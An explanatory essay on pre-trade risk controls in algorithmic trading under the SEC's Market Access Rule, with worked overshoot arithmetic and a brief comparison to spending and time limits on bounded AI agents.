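# Pre-trade risk controls in algorithmic trading as a precedent for bounded AI agents

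## What are pre-trade risk controls, and why does the law require them?

A pre-trade risk control is an automatic check that an order to buy or sell must pass before it reaches a market. The check compares the order with preset limits on the size of a single order, how far its price may be from the current market price, the number of orders sent in a short time, and the total money the sender may have at stake. Orders that pass go to the exchange, and the rest go back to the sender.

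Since 2011, the United States has required every broker with direct access to an exchange to run these checks. The requirement comes from Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The European Union has required much the same, in more detail, since 2018. Both sets of rules are a response to the shift to trading by software, which sends orders faster than any person can read them and, if faulty, can do great damage before anyone notices.

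### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy half a million shares of one company. A single order of that size would drive up the price, so the fund sends its instruction, which traders call the parent order, to a broker's trading software. The software buys the shares over the day through many smaller orders, called child orders. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *Trading Algorithms*, studied four standard algorithms that one provider ran for 961 clients between 2012 and 2016. The clients' 2.3 million parent orders produced 300 million child orders, or about 130 each. A portfolio manager may well have thought hard about a parent order, but nobody reviews each child order.

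The fund's own order system can check the order first and block a purchase that breaks the fund's rules. The broker's software runs the next checks. In *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls*, Shen (2021) argues for control code at every stage of the broker's process: when the software accepts the parent order, generates child orders, splits and routes them, and exchanges messages with the market. The exchange may then apply its own limits before the order reaches the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers.

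A check can stop an order before it reaches the exchange's matching engine without harming anyone else. If the engine finds no immediate match, the order waits in the exchange's order book, where the sender can still cancel it. Once the engine matches the order, it becomes a trade that the other party is entitled to rely on. Exchanges cancel some clearly erroneous trades, but not all. In December 2005, a trader at the Japanese brokerage Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen. The exchange's rules did not allow anyone to cancel the resulting trade. The SEC (2010) pointed out when it first proposed the Market Access Rule that a simple comparison with the quoted price would have kept the order from the market.

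Bad orders get through despite the many places to stop them, partly because each firm along the path can leave the work to the next. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, draws on interviews with more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology vendors. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which did not catch every erroneous order. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others, because checks take time.

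### Exposure, and the difference between checking and watching

A trader's position is what the trader holds at a given moment, such as 10,000 shares bought and not yet sold. Exposure also includes orders the trader has sent that may still turn into trades.

Suppose a broker limits a customer's exposure to $10 million. The customer holds $6 million of stock and has $3 million of buy orders waiting in the market, so the exposure is $9 million. The broker should reject a new $2 million order because it would raise the exposure to $11 million, even though the customer has so far bought only $6 million of stock. During the debate over the US rule, one commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades. The SEC (2010) refused in the release that adopted the rule, because software can place orders so quickly that a broker counting only completed trades would be warned after the customer had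 exceeded the limit.

A broker that treats every open order as a finished trade will sometimes reject harmless orders, since many orders never trade. The child orders that Beason and Wahal counted totaled $2.1 trillion, about three times the $675 billion that the clients wanted to buy or sell, presumably because the software kept withdrawing unfilled orders and submitting new ones.

In post-trade monitoring, by contrast, the exchange sends the trading firm and its broker a report of each completed trade, and a person or program compares the reports with the limits. At the time of the Chicago Fed interviews, some exchanges sent these reports within microseconds, while others sent them only hours later or at the end of the day. Because even a fast report arrives after the trade has been made, monitoring can stop further losses but cannot prevent the first one. How much it saves depends on how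 soon somebody acts.

Sometimes nobody acts soon enough. In 2009 the broker Southwest Securities received alerts from an exchange during the day that another broker, trading through it, had gone far over its credit limits. The trading went on until the close, and Southwest reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million. A more extreme story appears in the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). In 2003 an employee of a US trading firm, who had nothing to do with its algorithms, switched one on. The firm was insolvent 16 seconds later and took 47 minutes to find out. (The source is a remark by the head of the Eurex exchange at an industry conference, and the firm has no name in it, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

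Brokers still need both methods. Some forms of market manipulation show up only as a pattern across many completed trades, so a check on a single order can't reveal them. A pre-trade check also covers only the orders that pass through it. If a firm trades through several brokers on several exchanges, none of those brokers may be able to calculate its total exposure. The Chicago Fed found that some trading firms couldn't calculate their own total exposure either.

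### How automation changed the risk

Third Way's *The Need For Speed* quotes an SEC estimate that in 1975 a small investor's order took between several minutes and an hour to travel from a branch office to the exchange floor. Shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange traded mainly by hand until October 2006, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). Several people handled each order. They knew roughly where the market stood, and any of them might ask whether the customer really meant to sell at that price. The slowness of the process worked as an unintended risk control, though errors still got through, some of them expensive.

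Automation removed it within a few years. The research firm TABB Group estimated that algorithms did 30 percent of US stock trading in 2005 and about 70 percent in 2009.

The SEC illustrated the new danger with some arithmetic. A fast algorithm could send 1,000 orders a second. Suppose that one malfunctions and repeats an order for 300 shares at $20, and that two minutes pass before anyone notices:

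$$1{,}000 \times 120 = 120{,}000 \text{ orders}, \qquad 120{,}000 \times 300 \times \$20 = \$720 \text{ million}$$

Each of these orders is worth only $6,000 and looks like ordinary business, so neither a limit on the size of a single order nor a check on price would catch them. Either check can catch a mistyped order like Mizuho's, because the mistake is visible in that one order. To catch a repeating error like the SEC's runaway algorithm, a control has to count orders over time or add up the exposure they create.

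One such failure occurred in 2007, when a trader at Credit Suisse changed an algorithm's settings and set off a loop that sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes. The Chicago Fed interviewed firms in 2012 and found that two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money and all of the exchanges had experienced at least one runaway algorithm. The sample is small, but the researchers had expected fewer such cases. One firm had experienced two, because a programmer introduced a new bug while fixing the one that caused the first.

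### Unfiltered access

US law allows only registered brokers to be members of a stock exchange. Everyone else trades under a code that the market assigns to a broker, and the broker is legally responsible for all activity under that code. This makes the broker a gatekeeper, and customers' orders ordinarily pass through its systems before reaching the exchange.

By the late 2000s, many customers connected their own computers straight to the exchange and used only the broker's identifying code, an arrangement called sponsored access. Some still had to pass checks before their orders reached the exchange. Others faced none, which the industry called unfiltered or naked access. The broker might not even know what trades were being made in its name. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, compared unfiltered access to handing the car keys to a friend without a licence and letting him drive off alone,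 and she repeated the comparison when she introduced the proposed ban (Schapiro (2010), *Statement at SEC Open Meeting*).

Customers wanted to trade without risk checks because the checks slowed their orders. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second, make money by reaching a price first. They also lose money when they are slow, because others can take their outdated offers after prices have moved. These firms were already paying to place their servers next to the exchange's, since every 100 miles of distance added about a thousandth of a second. Removing a series of risk checks was an obvious way to save more time.

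Naked access is usually said to have accounted for 38 percent of US stock trading in 2009, up from 9 percent in 2005. The 38 percent figure comes from the consultancy Aite Group, which based it partly on its own estimates, and was reported in Spicer's Reuters story, *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*. One broker, Lime Brokerage, gave the SEC a range of 10 to 38 percent, so it is safer to treat 38 as the top of the range. Even at the low end, a tenth of the market would have been trading without a broker's check. Brokers disagreed about the risk. Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial offered unfiltered access, while JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs insisted on filters. Europe did not allow unfiltered access.

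The SEC required pre-trade checks because it thought competition could push brokers to drop them, even though a broker stands to lose its own money if a customer's program runs wild. Checks slow a broker down, and its fastest customers may leave for a broker that doesn't use them. If cautious brokers dropped their checks in response and something went wrong, the losses could spread to trading partners and the whole market. Critics replied that compulsory checks would slow trading, make it more expensive and burden brokers whose business posed little danger. The SEC conceded that the rule would probably have effects of this kind but judged it worthwhile. The argument for a uniform rule seems strong because the benefit of skipping a check goes to one broker and its customer, while much of the risk falls on other people.

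### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Four months after the SEC proposed the rule, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent and recovered, all within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) reconstructed the episode from trading records. A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, so it sold faster as trading grew heavier. The sale took about 20 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*; an earlier sale of as many contracts by the same company had taken more than five hours. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the fall but made it worse by quickly reselling what they had bought. Prices turned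 upward seconds after the exchange's system had automatically paused trading for five seconds.

The SEC cited the crash when it adopted the rule that November, though the crash is an awkward example of why the rule is needed. In response to the official findings, CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, said that its credit controls, order size limits and price bands had all worked as designed, and that the sale was a genuine hedge amounting to 1.3 percent of the day's volume in that contract. CME had an interest in defending its systems, but the official account also describes a deliberate sale and no typing error. Pre-trade controls can stop a firm from sending orders beyond its limits, but they do much less about many programs reacting to one another while each stays within its limits.

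### Bounded AI agents

A bounded AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own within limits on what it may do, how much and for how long. A company might let an agent buy supplies from approved sellers, up to $5,000 a day, until the end of the month, with no person approving each purchase. The program working through the pension fund's order has similar limits, whether or not it counts as AI. It may trade one company's shares, up to a set quantity, until the market closes. Shen concludes that because trading algorithms act autonomously, most of the controls on them must also be automatic, with manual intervention left for emergencies such as shutting the whole system down.

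Trading is an informative comparison because the law has required numerical limits on autonomous software there for more than a decade, although US law leaves most of the numbers to brokers. Trading is also well suited to such limits because orders consist largely of numbers that a machine can compare with a limit, they pass through a checkpoint on their way to the market, and a regulated firm is responsible for that checkpoint. If limits fail even under these conditions, that is a reason to doubt they will work where conditions are worse.

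The Market Access Rule did not prevent a large loss at the US trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying with the rule, faulty software lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

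## How does a check stop an order, and how is the limit chosen?

In code, a pre-trade control can be very short. Shen gives an invented example in which an algorithm accepts parent orders worth up to $128 million. It needs only two lines: if the order's value exceeds the limit, the program marks the order as rejected. (Some limits only hold the order until a trader confirms it.)

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rules out two ways for a US broker to handle an order that fails a check. The broker may not send the order with a cancellation right behind it, a technique called "chase and cancel", because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives. It also may not scramble the order so that the exchange can't process it, because garbled orders could cause problems at the exchange.

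The check also has to run when a sender changes an order that is already waiting in the market. Otherwise a program could get an order for 100 shares accepted and then amend it to 100,000. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends this check on changed orders in *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024). It also recommends blocking every order in a product with no size limit set, so that a missing limit doesn't let orders of any size through.

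Firms place the checks at different points along an order's path. The simplest checks need only the order and a current price. Others need a record of what the program has sent in the last few seconds, or of everything the firm holds, which is harder to keep up to date.

### Price and size

A price collar compares an order's limit price, the worst price the sender will accept, with a reference price, usually the current market price. If a stock trades at $50 and the collar is 5 percent, orders priced between $47.50 and $52.50 pass.

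The collar depends on a good reference price. If the data feed freezes while the market moves, the collar will reject sensible orders and let through bad ones. FIA therefore recommends a separate check on the incoming data, including the time since the last update and the size of any jump in price. If the data fails the check, orders should stop while someone investigates. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommends having a substitute reference price ready, such as the last sale or the previous day's closing price.

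Even with perfect data, a collar can fail to stop a runaway program because the collar moves with the price. Suppose a faulty program keeps buying the $50 stock, and each burst of orders raises the price by 1 percent. Each new order is close to the latest price, so it passes, and after 20 bursts the stock costs about $61. One remedy on FINRA's list is to record the price when the first child order goes out and compare later ones with it. A 5 percent collar around the original $50 would stop the buying after the fifth burst.

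Size limits cap the number of shares in an order, its value, or both. With a share limit alone, the dollar value allowed depends on the stock's price. An order for 10,000 shares is worth $50,000 at $5 a share and $50 million at $5,000 a share. The Chicago Fed collected examples of the errors these limits are meant to stop. In 2002 a trader at Bear Stearns entered an order to sell $4 billion of stock instead of $4 million, and more than $600 million changed hands before anyone caught the error. In 2007 a trader at Morgan Stanley ordered 100,000 shares using a tool that multiplied the entry by 1,000. The order should have been for $10.8 million, but $875.3 million of stock had traded by the time the bank cancelled it.

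A value cap of, say, $100 million would have stopped both orders. At Morgan Stanley, though, the check would have had to come after the multiplication, because the trader typed an unremarkable 100,000 shares.

Some typing errors get past any size limit. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. The order is still worth $4,000 and contains fewer shares, so it passes the limits on both value and share count, but the price collar rejects it. If the sender sets no limit price and accepts whatever the market offers, the collar has no price to check, so controlling these orders depends more on the size limits.

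### Repeated orders

To catch a program stuck in a loop, a control must keep a record of earlier orders. For example, a duplicate check might look for orders in the same stock with the same size and price within a few seconds of each other.

But programs also repeat orders when they are working properly. An algorithm that buys 200 shares every few seconds may be doing what the client wants. Several commenters on the US rule raised this objection, and the SEC replied that brokers could design the test around each customer's trading patterns and order history. A strict test for identical orders would also miss a faulty program that varies the size slightly each time.

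FIA describes a related control that disables a strategy after it has traded and re-entered the market a set number of times without human intervention. The strategy stays disabled until an authorized person turns it back on.

A message throttle counts all messages, identical or not, and can reject those above a certain rate. FIA warns that it should never reject a cancellation. If it did, the sender could not withdraw unwanted orders when it most needed to. In the Credit Suisse loop of 2007, which averaged 500 messages a second, the New York Stock Exchange rejected about 400,000 of the 600,000 messages but not the other 200,000, according to the Chicago Fed.

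A throttle limits how fast a program can do damage, but a program that stays just under the permitted rate can keep doing damage all day. One exchange told the Chicago Fed in 2012 that it could detect a runaway algorithm that had a large effect on prices, but not one that slowly built up a position.

### Child orders against their parent

When software splits up a parent order, the parent itself provides a limit, because the child orders should never add up to more than the client asked for. A limit on each child order is not enough, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). (ESMA is the EU's securities markets regulator.) Firms should also keep a running total and compare it with the parent, precisely in order to catch loops. The software rejects a new child order if:

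$$\text{shares traded} + \text{shares in open orders} + \text{shares in the new order} > \text{shares in the parent order}$$

The total should leave out cancelled orders, because software often replaces them and counting both would block a lot of normal trading.

This check can stop a loop almost at once, but only if both the parent order and the count are right. If the client adds a zero by mistake, the check will allow child orders up to the wrong total, so ESMA expects size limits on the parent order too. If the fault is in the software's own record of completed trades, the total may never rise and the check may never trip. Some programs, such as a market maker's, have no parent order because they offer to buy and sell all day with no fixed quantity to reach.

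### Total exposure

The exposure check covers everything at once. It rejects an order if:

$$\text{positions} + \text{open orders} + \text{new order} > \text{limit}$$

A firm has to decide how to measure each part of the formula, including whether sales cancel out purchases. Suppose a program buys 200 shares at $50, sells them a moment later at a slight loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Its net position never exceeds $10,000, so a net exposure limit above that amount would never stop the program, even as its losses mount. The New York Stock Exchange offers brokers a daily gross limit that counts both purchases and sales as positive amounts, according to the rule text it filed with the SEC. Each round trip would add about $20,000 to that total. But selling shares to get out of a position also adds to the total, so a firm that has reached its gross limit could be unable to send the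 orders that would reduce its risk.

A firm must also decide how much an open order counts toward the limit. The SEC lets brokers discount open orders according to how likely they are to trade, as long as they keep checking their estimates. If a broker counts open orders at 10 percent of their value, a $20 million limit allows $200 million of open buy orders. But a sudden fall in prices could make the estimate wrong and fill all of those orders together, and the customer would then own ten times what the limit was meant to allow.

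A broker may also need to limit a customer's total exposure across several exchanges. The SEC gives the example of a $1 million limit across five exchanges. The broker can set a separate limit of $200,000 at each one, and the total can't exceed $1 million even if the five systems never share data. But the broker may not raise one limit because another has unused room, so a customer who trades on only one exchange that day can use only $200,000 of the credit.

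FIA, writing about futures, doubts that a pre-trade check can measure a customer's credit at all, partly because firms struggle to collect accurate opening positions in time. It would instead use the pre-trade limit as a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading and calculate credit from completed trades.

The US requirement for securities is more modest than this objection suggests. SEC staff say a broker should consider the customer's trading in all markets when choosing the limit, but need only count securities orders going to exchanges and similar venues toward it. This limit can't show whether the customer is solvent, but it caps the damage the customer can do through that broker's connection, which seems reason enough to have one.

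### How far exposure can overshoot

Suppose a program has a parent order for 1,000 shares at $50 and splits it into child orders of 200 shares. Because of a fault, it sends 100 of these orders a second and doesn't stop. Each order is worth $10,000, so exposure grows by $1 million a second.

| Control | When it stops the program | Exposure by then |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap on each order | Never | No ceiling |
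| Child orders checked against the 1,000-share parent | At the sixth order | $50,000 |
| $20 million exposure limit, current data | After 20 seconds | $20 million |
| $20 million exposure limit, data five minutes old | After 5 minutes 20 seconds | $320 million |
| A person, with no automatic limit | After 45 minutes | $2.7 billion |

The cap on each order is useless here because each order is worth only 1 percent of the cap. The parent check works best because five child orders use up the 1,000 shares. The exposure limit works if its data are current. If the data are five minutes old, the check registers no exposure for the first five minutes and takes another 20 seconds to register $20 million.

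The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Let *r* be the number of orders a second, *v* the value of each order, *L* the limit and *d* the delay in seconds. After *t* seconds the true exposure is *rvt*, but a check using old data reads only *rv*(*t* − *d*). It trips when that figure reaches *L*, which happens at:

$$t = \frac{L}{rv} + d$$

Multiplying this time by *rv* gives the true exposure when the program stops:

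$$L + rvd$$

The overshoot, the amount by which exposure exceeds the limit, is therefore:

$$\text{overshoot} = \text{order rate} \times \text{order value} \times \text{delay}$$

In the example, the overshoot is 100 × $10,000 × 300, or $300 million. If the rate varies, the overshoot is the value of all the orders sent during the delay. The same arithmetic applies to the SEC's runaway algorithm. The Chicago Fed reported that Robert Colby, a former SEC official, gave a similar warning in 2009. He said that in a two-minute delay, a customer without pre-trade checks could make hundreds of thousands of trades worth billions of dollars.

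The overshoot does not depend on the limit. Halving the limit from $20 million to $10 million lowers the final exposure only from $320 million to $310 million. Keeping the $20 million limit but cutting the delay from five minutes to one second lowers it to $21 million. A firm with slow data therefore gains little from a stricter exposure limit.

The simpler checks can help a lot, including the per-order cap that never tripped. A throttle limits the order rate and a size cap limits the value of each order, so together they limit the worst possible overshoot. With a throttle of 100 orders a second, a $1 million cap and a five-minute delay, the overshoot could reach $30 billion. A cap of $20,000, still twice the size of the program's normal orders, would reduce that to $600 million.

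The delay can also grow during a fault. FIA notes that at high message rates, firms may still be processing old messages when new ones arrive. A runaway program can therefore delay the data that the exposure check needs, so doubling the order rate may more than double the overshoot.

Early warnings also give staff little time to act. The SEC suggests alerting them as a customer approaches the limit, which makes sense in normal trading. In the example, an alert at 80 percent of the $20 million limit would come four seconds before the limit was reached.

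Exposure is different from loss. If the firm with $2.7 billion of unwanted stock sold it for an average of 1 percent less than it paid, it would lose $27 million. The loss on a large holding is usually more than 1 percent, because selling it pushes down the price.

### Choosing the number

A limit that is too tight blocks legitimate trades. A client's order waits while the price moves, or the firm can't offset a risk it has already taken. Firms are tempted to set the limit too loose because it then blocks nothing and causes no day-to-day problems.

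Suppose that Shen's $128 million cap on parent orders is in place, and that the largest real order in recent months was about 30 percent of that, or $38 million. If someone adds a zero to a $10 million order, the resulting $100 million order passes. A $50 million cap would catch an extra zero on any order above $5 million, while leaving some room for real orders to grow. Shen suggests that a firm consider lowering the limit when it consistently uses so little of it. The firm also needs an agreed procedure for the rare real order that exceeds the limit.

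The right limit on order size also depends on liquidity, meaning how much of a security people can trade without moving its price much. An order for 50,000 shares is 0.1% of the daily volume in a stock that trades 50 million shares a day, but half the daily volume in one that trades 100,000. NYSE therefore lets firms set the maximum order size as a percentage of a stock's average daily volume.

The daily average can mislead, though. A stock may trade a million shares a day but have only 2,000 on offer near the current price at any moment. An order for 1 percent of the daily volume would be five times that amount. New offers take time to replace those that have traded, so a pause between orders can matter as much as their size. FINRA expects firms to consider both the liquidity actually available and how long this replacement takes.

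Volatility mostly affects the price collar. A 1 percent collar leaves plenty of room if a stock normally moves 0.2 percent in a minute. If bad news makes it move 2 percent a minute, the same collar will reject ordinary orders unless the reference price keeps up. FIA advises exchanges to recalculate their price bands regularly, since bands can become too narrow in stressed markets or in products that rarely trade. A wider collar lets through more mistakes, so a firm that widens its collar in a volatile market may want to tighten its size limits.

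A firm's capital determines how high the limit can be, and the overshoot formula helps calculate that maximum. Suppose a firm can afford to lose $50 million and assumes it would lose at most 10 percent of the value of an unwanted position while selling it. It can then survive $500 million of exposure. If its data are five minutes old and exposure could overshoot the limit by $300 million, the limit should be no higher than $200 million. Under the same assumptions, a firm that can afford to lose only $30 million can survive $300 million of exposure, which the overshoot alone could reach. No limit above zero would protect this firm, so it needs faster data or a slower program.

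In practice, nobody knows the loss rate in advance. SEC staff accept that the choice of limit is a business judgment, but they expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a particular figure, how that figure meaningfully limits exposure, and how it checks that the figure is still appropriate.

Traders should not set a limit alone because, although they know the market best, they also gain the most from a loose limit. FIA wants staff who are independent of trading to manage position limits whenever possible. ESMA recommends that traders, risk managers and compliance staff set the limits together, with support from the technology department. One exception is the limit on repeated trades, which FIA leaves to the trading firm because a broker or exchange may not know how often a particular strategy should trade.

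Someone must also control later changes to the limit. Shen asks where the system stores the $128 million figure and who can overwrite it. SEC staff say a broker may raise a customer's credit limit after the customer reaches it, if the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records the reason. FINRA recommends a process for returning temporarily raised limits to their original values. Without such a process, a temporary increase can become permanent.

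Firms can look for bad limits by counting how often each one trips, and ESMA expects them to collect these figures. Frequent rejections may mean that the limit is too tight, that clients have started to place larger orders, or that a program keeps making mistakes. If a limit never trips, the firm may be careful, or the limit may be too high to matter. FINRA's inspection findings include unreasonable thresholds. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the rejected orders and compare the limit with normal trading.

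A firm gets better evidence from a back-test, in which it runs past orders through a proposed limit and counts how many legitimate ones would have been blocked. Past orders may contain few serious errors, so the firm should also test some invented ones. FINRA suggests testing a large order in a rarely traded or high-priced security, and confirming that the block works when an order exceeds the limit. ESMA expects tests before a control goes into use, and again after a major change in the market or an incident that casts doubt on the control. For a firm that relied on a $1 million cap per order, a simulated loop of $10,000 orders would have shown within seconds that the cap didn't stop them.

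## What does US law require of firms that send automated orders?

The Market Access Rule sets out which kinds of limit a broker must have and who must control them, but it leaves the broker to choose the numbers, such as dollar ceilings, price bands and order rates. The rule's text takes up less than two of the 35 pages that the SEC published when it adopted the rule in November 2010. In much of the rest, the SEC explains its reasons and responds to 47 comment letters.

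Under paragraph (a), a broker has market access if it can trade directly on an exchange as a member or on an alternative trading system, a privately run venue that matches buyers and sellers but is not an exchange. The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would have to comply.

Unlike exchanges, some alternative trading systems admit funds and other firms that are not brokers. Under the first draft of the rule, their orders would have reached the market without going through a broker. The SEC closed this gap by requiring the broker that runs such a system to check those orders.

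The rule covers orders that people type as well as orders that programs generate. SEC staff said in their 2014 answers to common questions that it also covers market makers' standing offers to buy and sell. A broker may check an order by hand only if people handle it from start to finish, as when a floor broker takes it by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to complete the trade, the checks must be automatic.

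### The limits a broker must have

Paragraph (b) gives brokers a general duty to "establish, document, and maintain" controls and supervisory procedures that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. They must also keep a written description of these controls and procedures. Paragraph (c) lists the controls every broker needs. The SEC called the financial controls on this list a baseline, to which a broker may add others that suit its business.

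The financial controls are in (c)(1). The broker's system must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on exposure. The SEC calls this limit a credit threshold for customers and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower limits, for example on one industry or one security.

The system must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to be duplicates. The broker has to apply the price and size tests to single orders "or over a short period of time", so the tests also cover a runaway program that sends many orders quickly.

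The controls in (c)(2) deal with other trading laws, some of which a broker must obey before an order goes in. For example, a broker can't send an ordinary order while the exchange has halted trading in the stock, and someone must normally find shares to borrow before a customer sells borrowed shares. The system must block orders that would break these laws, along with orders in any security that the broker or customer may not trade.

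Paragraph (c)(2) also requires brokers to keep unauthorized people off their trading systems. The SEC expects brokers to vet users, verify their identity and keep the equipment physically secure. Finally, the broker's surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately, although they may look for manipulation later. Several commenters worried that (c)(2) would create new legal duties. The SEC replied that the paragraph only required brokers to have the means to meet their existing duties at the speed of modern trading.

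### What "reasonably designed" means

Fixed thresholds would have made the rule easier to enforce, but the same thresholds were unlikely to suit 1,375 firms. For example, the SEC expected checks for duplicate orders to be looser for high-frequency traders than for small investors.

The SEC expects brokers to look into each customer's finances and trading patterns before they set a limit. Suppose two brokers each give a customer a $50 million limit. One customer is a fund with $2 billion in assets that trades about $30 million of stock a day, and the other is a trading firm with $2 million of capital. If the trading firm bought $50 million of stock, a 4 percent fall in prices would wipe out its capital, and its broker could have to bear any further loss. The fund's broker could probably defend its limit, but the trading firm's broker would have a much harder time.

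Since the standard applies to the design of the controls, one bad order that gets through doesn't by itself prove a violation. A broker can break the rule without losing any money, for instance by setting a ceiling so high that it has no effect.

Some brokers disliked the uncertainty in the rule, which requires narrower limits by industry or security only "where appropriate". Deutsche Bank feared that the SEC could find a broker in violation for not setting them. The SEC kept the wording, saying it gave brokers flexibility. Deutsche Bank's concern was reasonable, though, because a broker that chooses its own limits may not learn that the regulator finds them unreasonable until an inspection or a lawsuit.

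### Who controls the limits

Paragraph (d) requires a broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some brokers accepted a customer's assurance that it had suitable checks. Now the broker's own staff must be able to watch the controls in real time, and only they may decide to change them, for example by raising a customer's limit. SEC staff said in 2014 that a broker may not give this power even to a sister company.

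The broker may buy the software from a vendor or use an exchange's tools instead of writing its own, and the system may run on the vendor's premises. The vendor may adjust a limit only if the broker specifically tells it to each time. The staff also accepted that the controls could sit on the customer's premises if the broker rigorously checked their security and kept monitoring it.

The vendor must be independent of the customer. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, argued that software built by customers could work just as well. Lime Brokerage suggested that a broker could buy a customer's system and lock the customer out of it. The SEC accepted that some customers had effective systems but refused to allow either arrangement, because customers who built the controls on their own trading would in effect be policing themselves. Customers may add stricter limits, but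 the broker can't rely on those limits to meet its own duty.

A broker can't rely solely on a vendor's assurance that it is independent of the customer or that its product works. Staff suggested that brokers look up who owns the vendor, check for business ties between the vendor and the customer, and ask both to certify their independence.

Paragraph (d) makes one exception, for customers that are brokers themselves. Suppose a small broker sends its clients' orders to an exchange through a larger broker. The larger broker might see only a single combined account, while the small broker knows each client. The paragraph therefore allows the larger broker to give the small broker control, by contract, of specific regulatory checks, such as watching for wash sales, in which a client trades with itself to create a false appearance of activity.

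The larger broker must first investigate whether the smaller one can do the job, and must then keep reviewing its work. The larger broker remains responsible if the checks fail. It may never hand over the exposure limits or the checks for mistaken orders. According to the staff answers, the exception doesn't apply when the smaller broker is trading for itself.

### The yearly review

Paragraph (e) requires brokers to review their controls regularly and fix problems promptly. A broker must review its whole market access business at least once a year. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

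Trading software can change every week, and the SEC expects brokers to have written procedures for adjusting their controls when the business changes or a weakness appears. A broker that installs a new trading system in February shouldn't wait for a December review to adjust its controls.

Some commenters wanted a chief risk officer or an outside firm to sign the certificate. Lek Securities, a broker, argued that a chief executive is unlikely to be a specialist in computerized controls and would probably have to hire a consultant. The SEC replied that compliance staff would do most of the work, and its cost estimate allowed five hours of the chief executive's time. It wanted the chief executive to sign partly to get business and compliance staff to work together. Five hours is too little time to examine a large broker's systems in detail, so the certificate is better evidence of who is accountable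 for the controls than of whether they work.

### Why the duty falls on the broker

The rule places the duty on the broker, not on whoever writes a trading program or on a fund that uses one to trade through a broker. The SEC chose the broker because the broker is already responsible for all trading under its identifying code and takes on the immediate financial risk of every order.

Regulating brokers is also practical. A rule for brokers covers every order on every stock exchange, whoever wrote the program behind it. The broker can check an order's price, its size and the exposure it creates without seeing the program's code. A rule for software authors would have to define trading software, identify who writes it, and decide who is responsible when a firm modifies a program it bought.

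Several brokers wanted the exchanges to do some of the checking, since an exchange can treat all incoming orders alike. The SEC let brokers use the exchanges' tools but kept the brokers responsible for the checks. An exchange would struggle to enforce a limit on a customer's total exposure because it sees only the orders sent to it.

The SEC required checks before the trade because exposure can build up within seconds, as its $720 million example showed, and because bad trades can mislead others in the market. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm drove Google's shares down as much as 93 percent near the end of the day, and many trades had to be canceled. Blocking such orders reduces the number of trades that need canceling and makes published prices more reliable.

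The rule also had to cover every broker at once to remove the competitive pressure to drop checks. Even Wedbush, which had offered unfiltered access, supported applying certain checks to all orders because this would end the speed advantage of skipping them. The SEC wanted the same standard on every exchange so that brokers couldn't choose the one with the weakest rules.

Some commenters wanted to limit the rule to unfiltered access, leaving out ordinary customer business and brokers' own trading. The SEC answered that software faults and typing errors can happen in any kind of trading. The Managed Funds Association argued that the rule shouldn't favor a broker's own trading over its customers'. The wide scope soon mattered because the trouble at Knight Capital, the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, came from the firm's own software.

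The rule leaves brokers some room to compete over risk. No broker may offer a connection without checks, but each sets its own limits, so one could attract customers with looser ones. Only the "reasonably designed" standard restrains this, and it works only if inspectors are willing to challenge a broker's judgment.

### Cost, delay and duplicated checks

The SEC estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $114 million initially and $113 million a year after that, or roughly $83,000 and $82,000 per broker. Commenters expected to pay far more. ConvergEx, a brokerage group, put the price of an outside vendor's controls at over $1 million a year, and Wedbush estimated more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed.

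This explains only part of the gap. The SEC also estimated that the technology would cost about $270,000 for a broker that had to build a system from scratch, while one commenter estimated about $750,000 to build one in-house. Firms that oppose a rule have a reason to overestimate its cost, but the SEC's figure looks low for a large broker with many customers who trade at high speed.

The totals cover technology and compliance work but leave out the cost of slower trading. Commenters warned that some small trading firms' algorithms would stop working if their orders had to pass through a broker's checks. They also said that small brokers used sponsored access to pool their trades and qualify for lower exchange fees. The SEC conceded that the rule might hurt small brokers. But it said that the ban on unfiltered access applied to brokers of all sizes, and that only about 21 of the 1,375 brokers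 were small businesses. It counted only brokers with $500,000 of capital or less as small businesses, however, and a much larger firm could still struggle to compete with a big bank.

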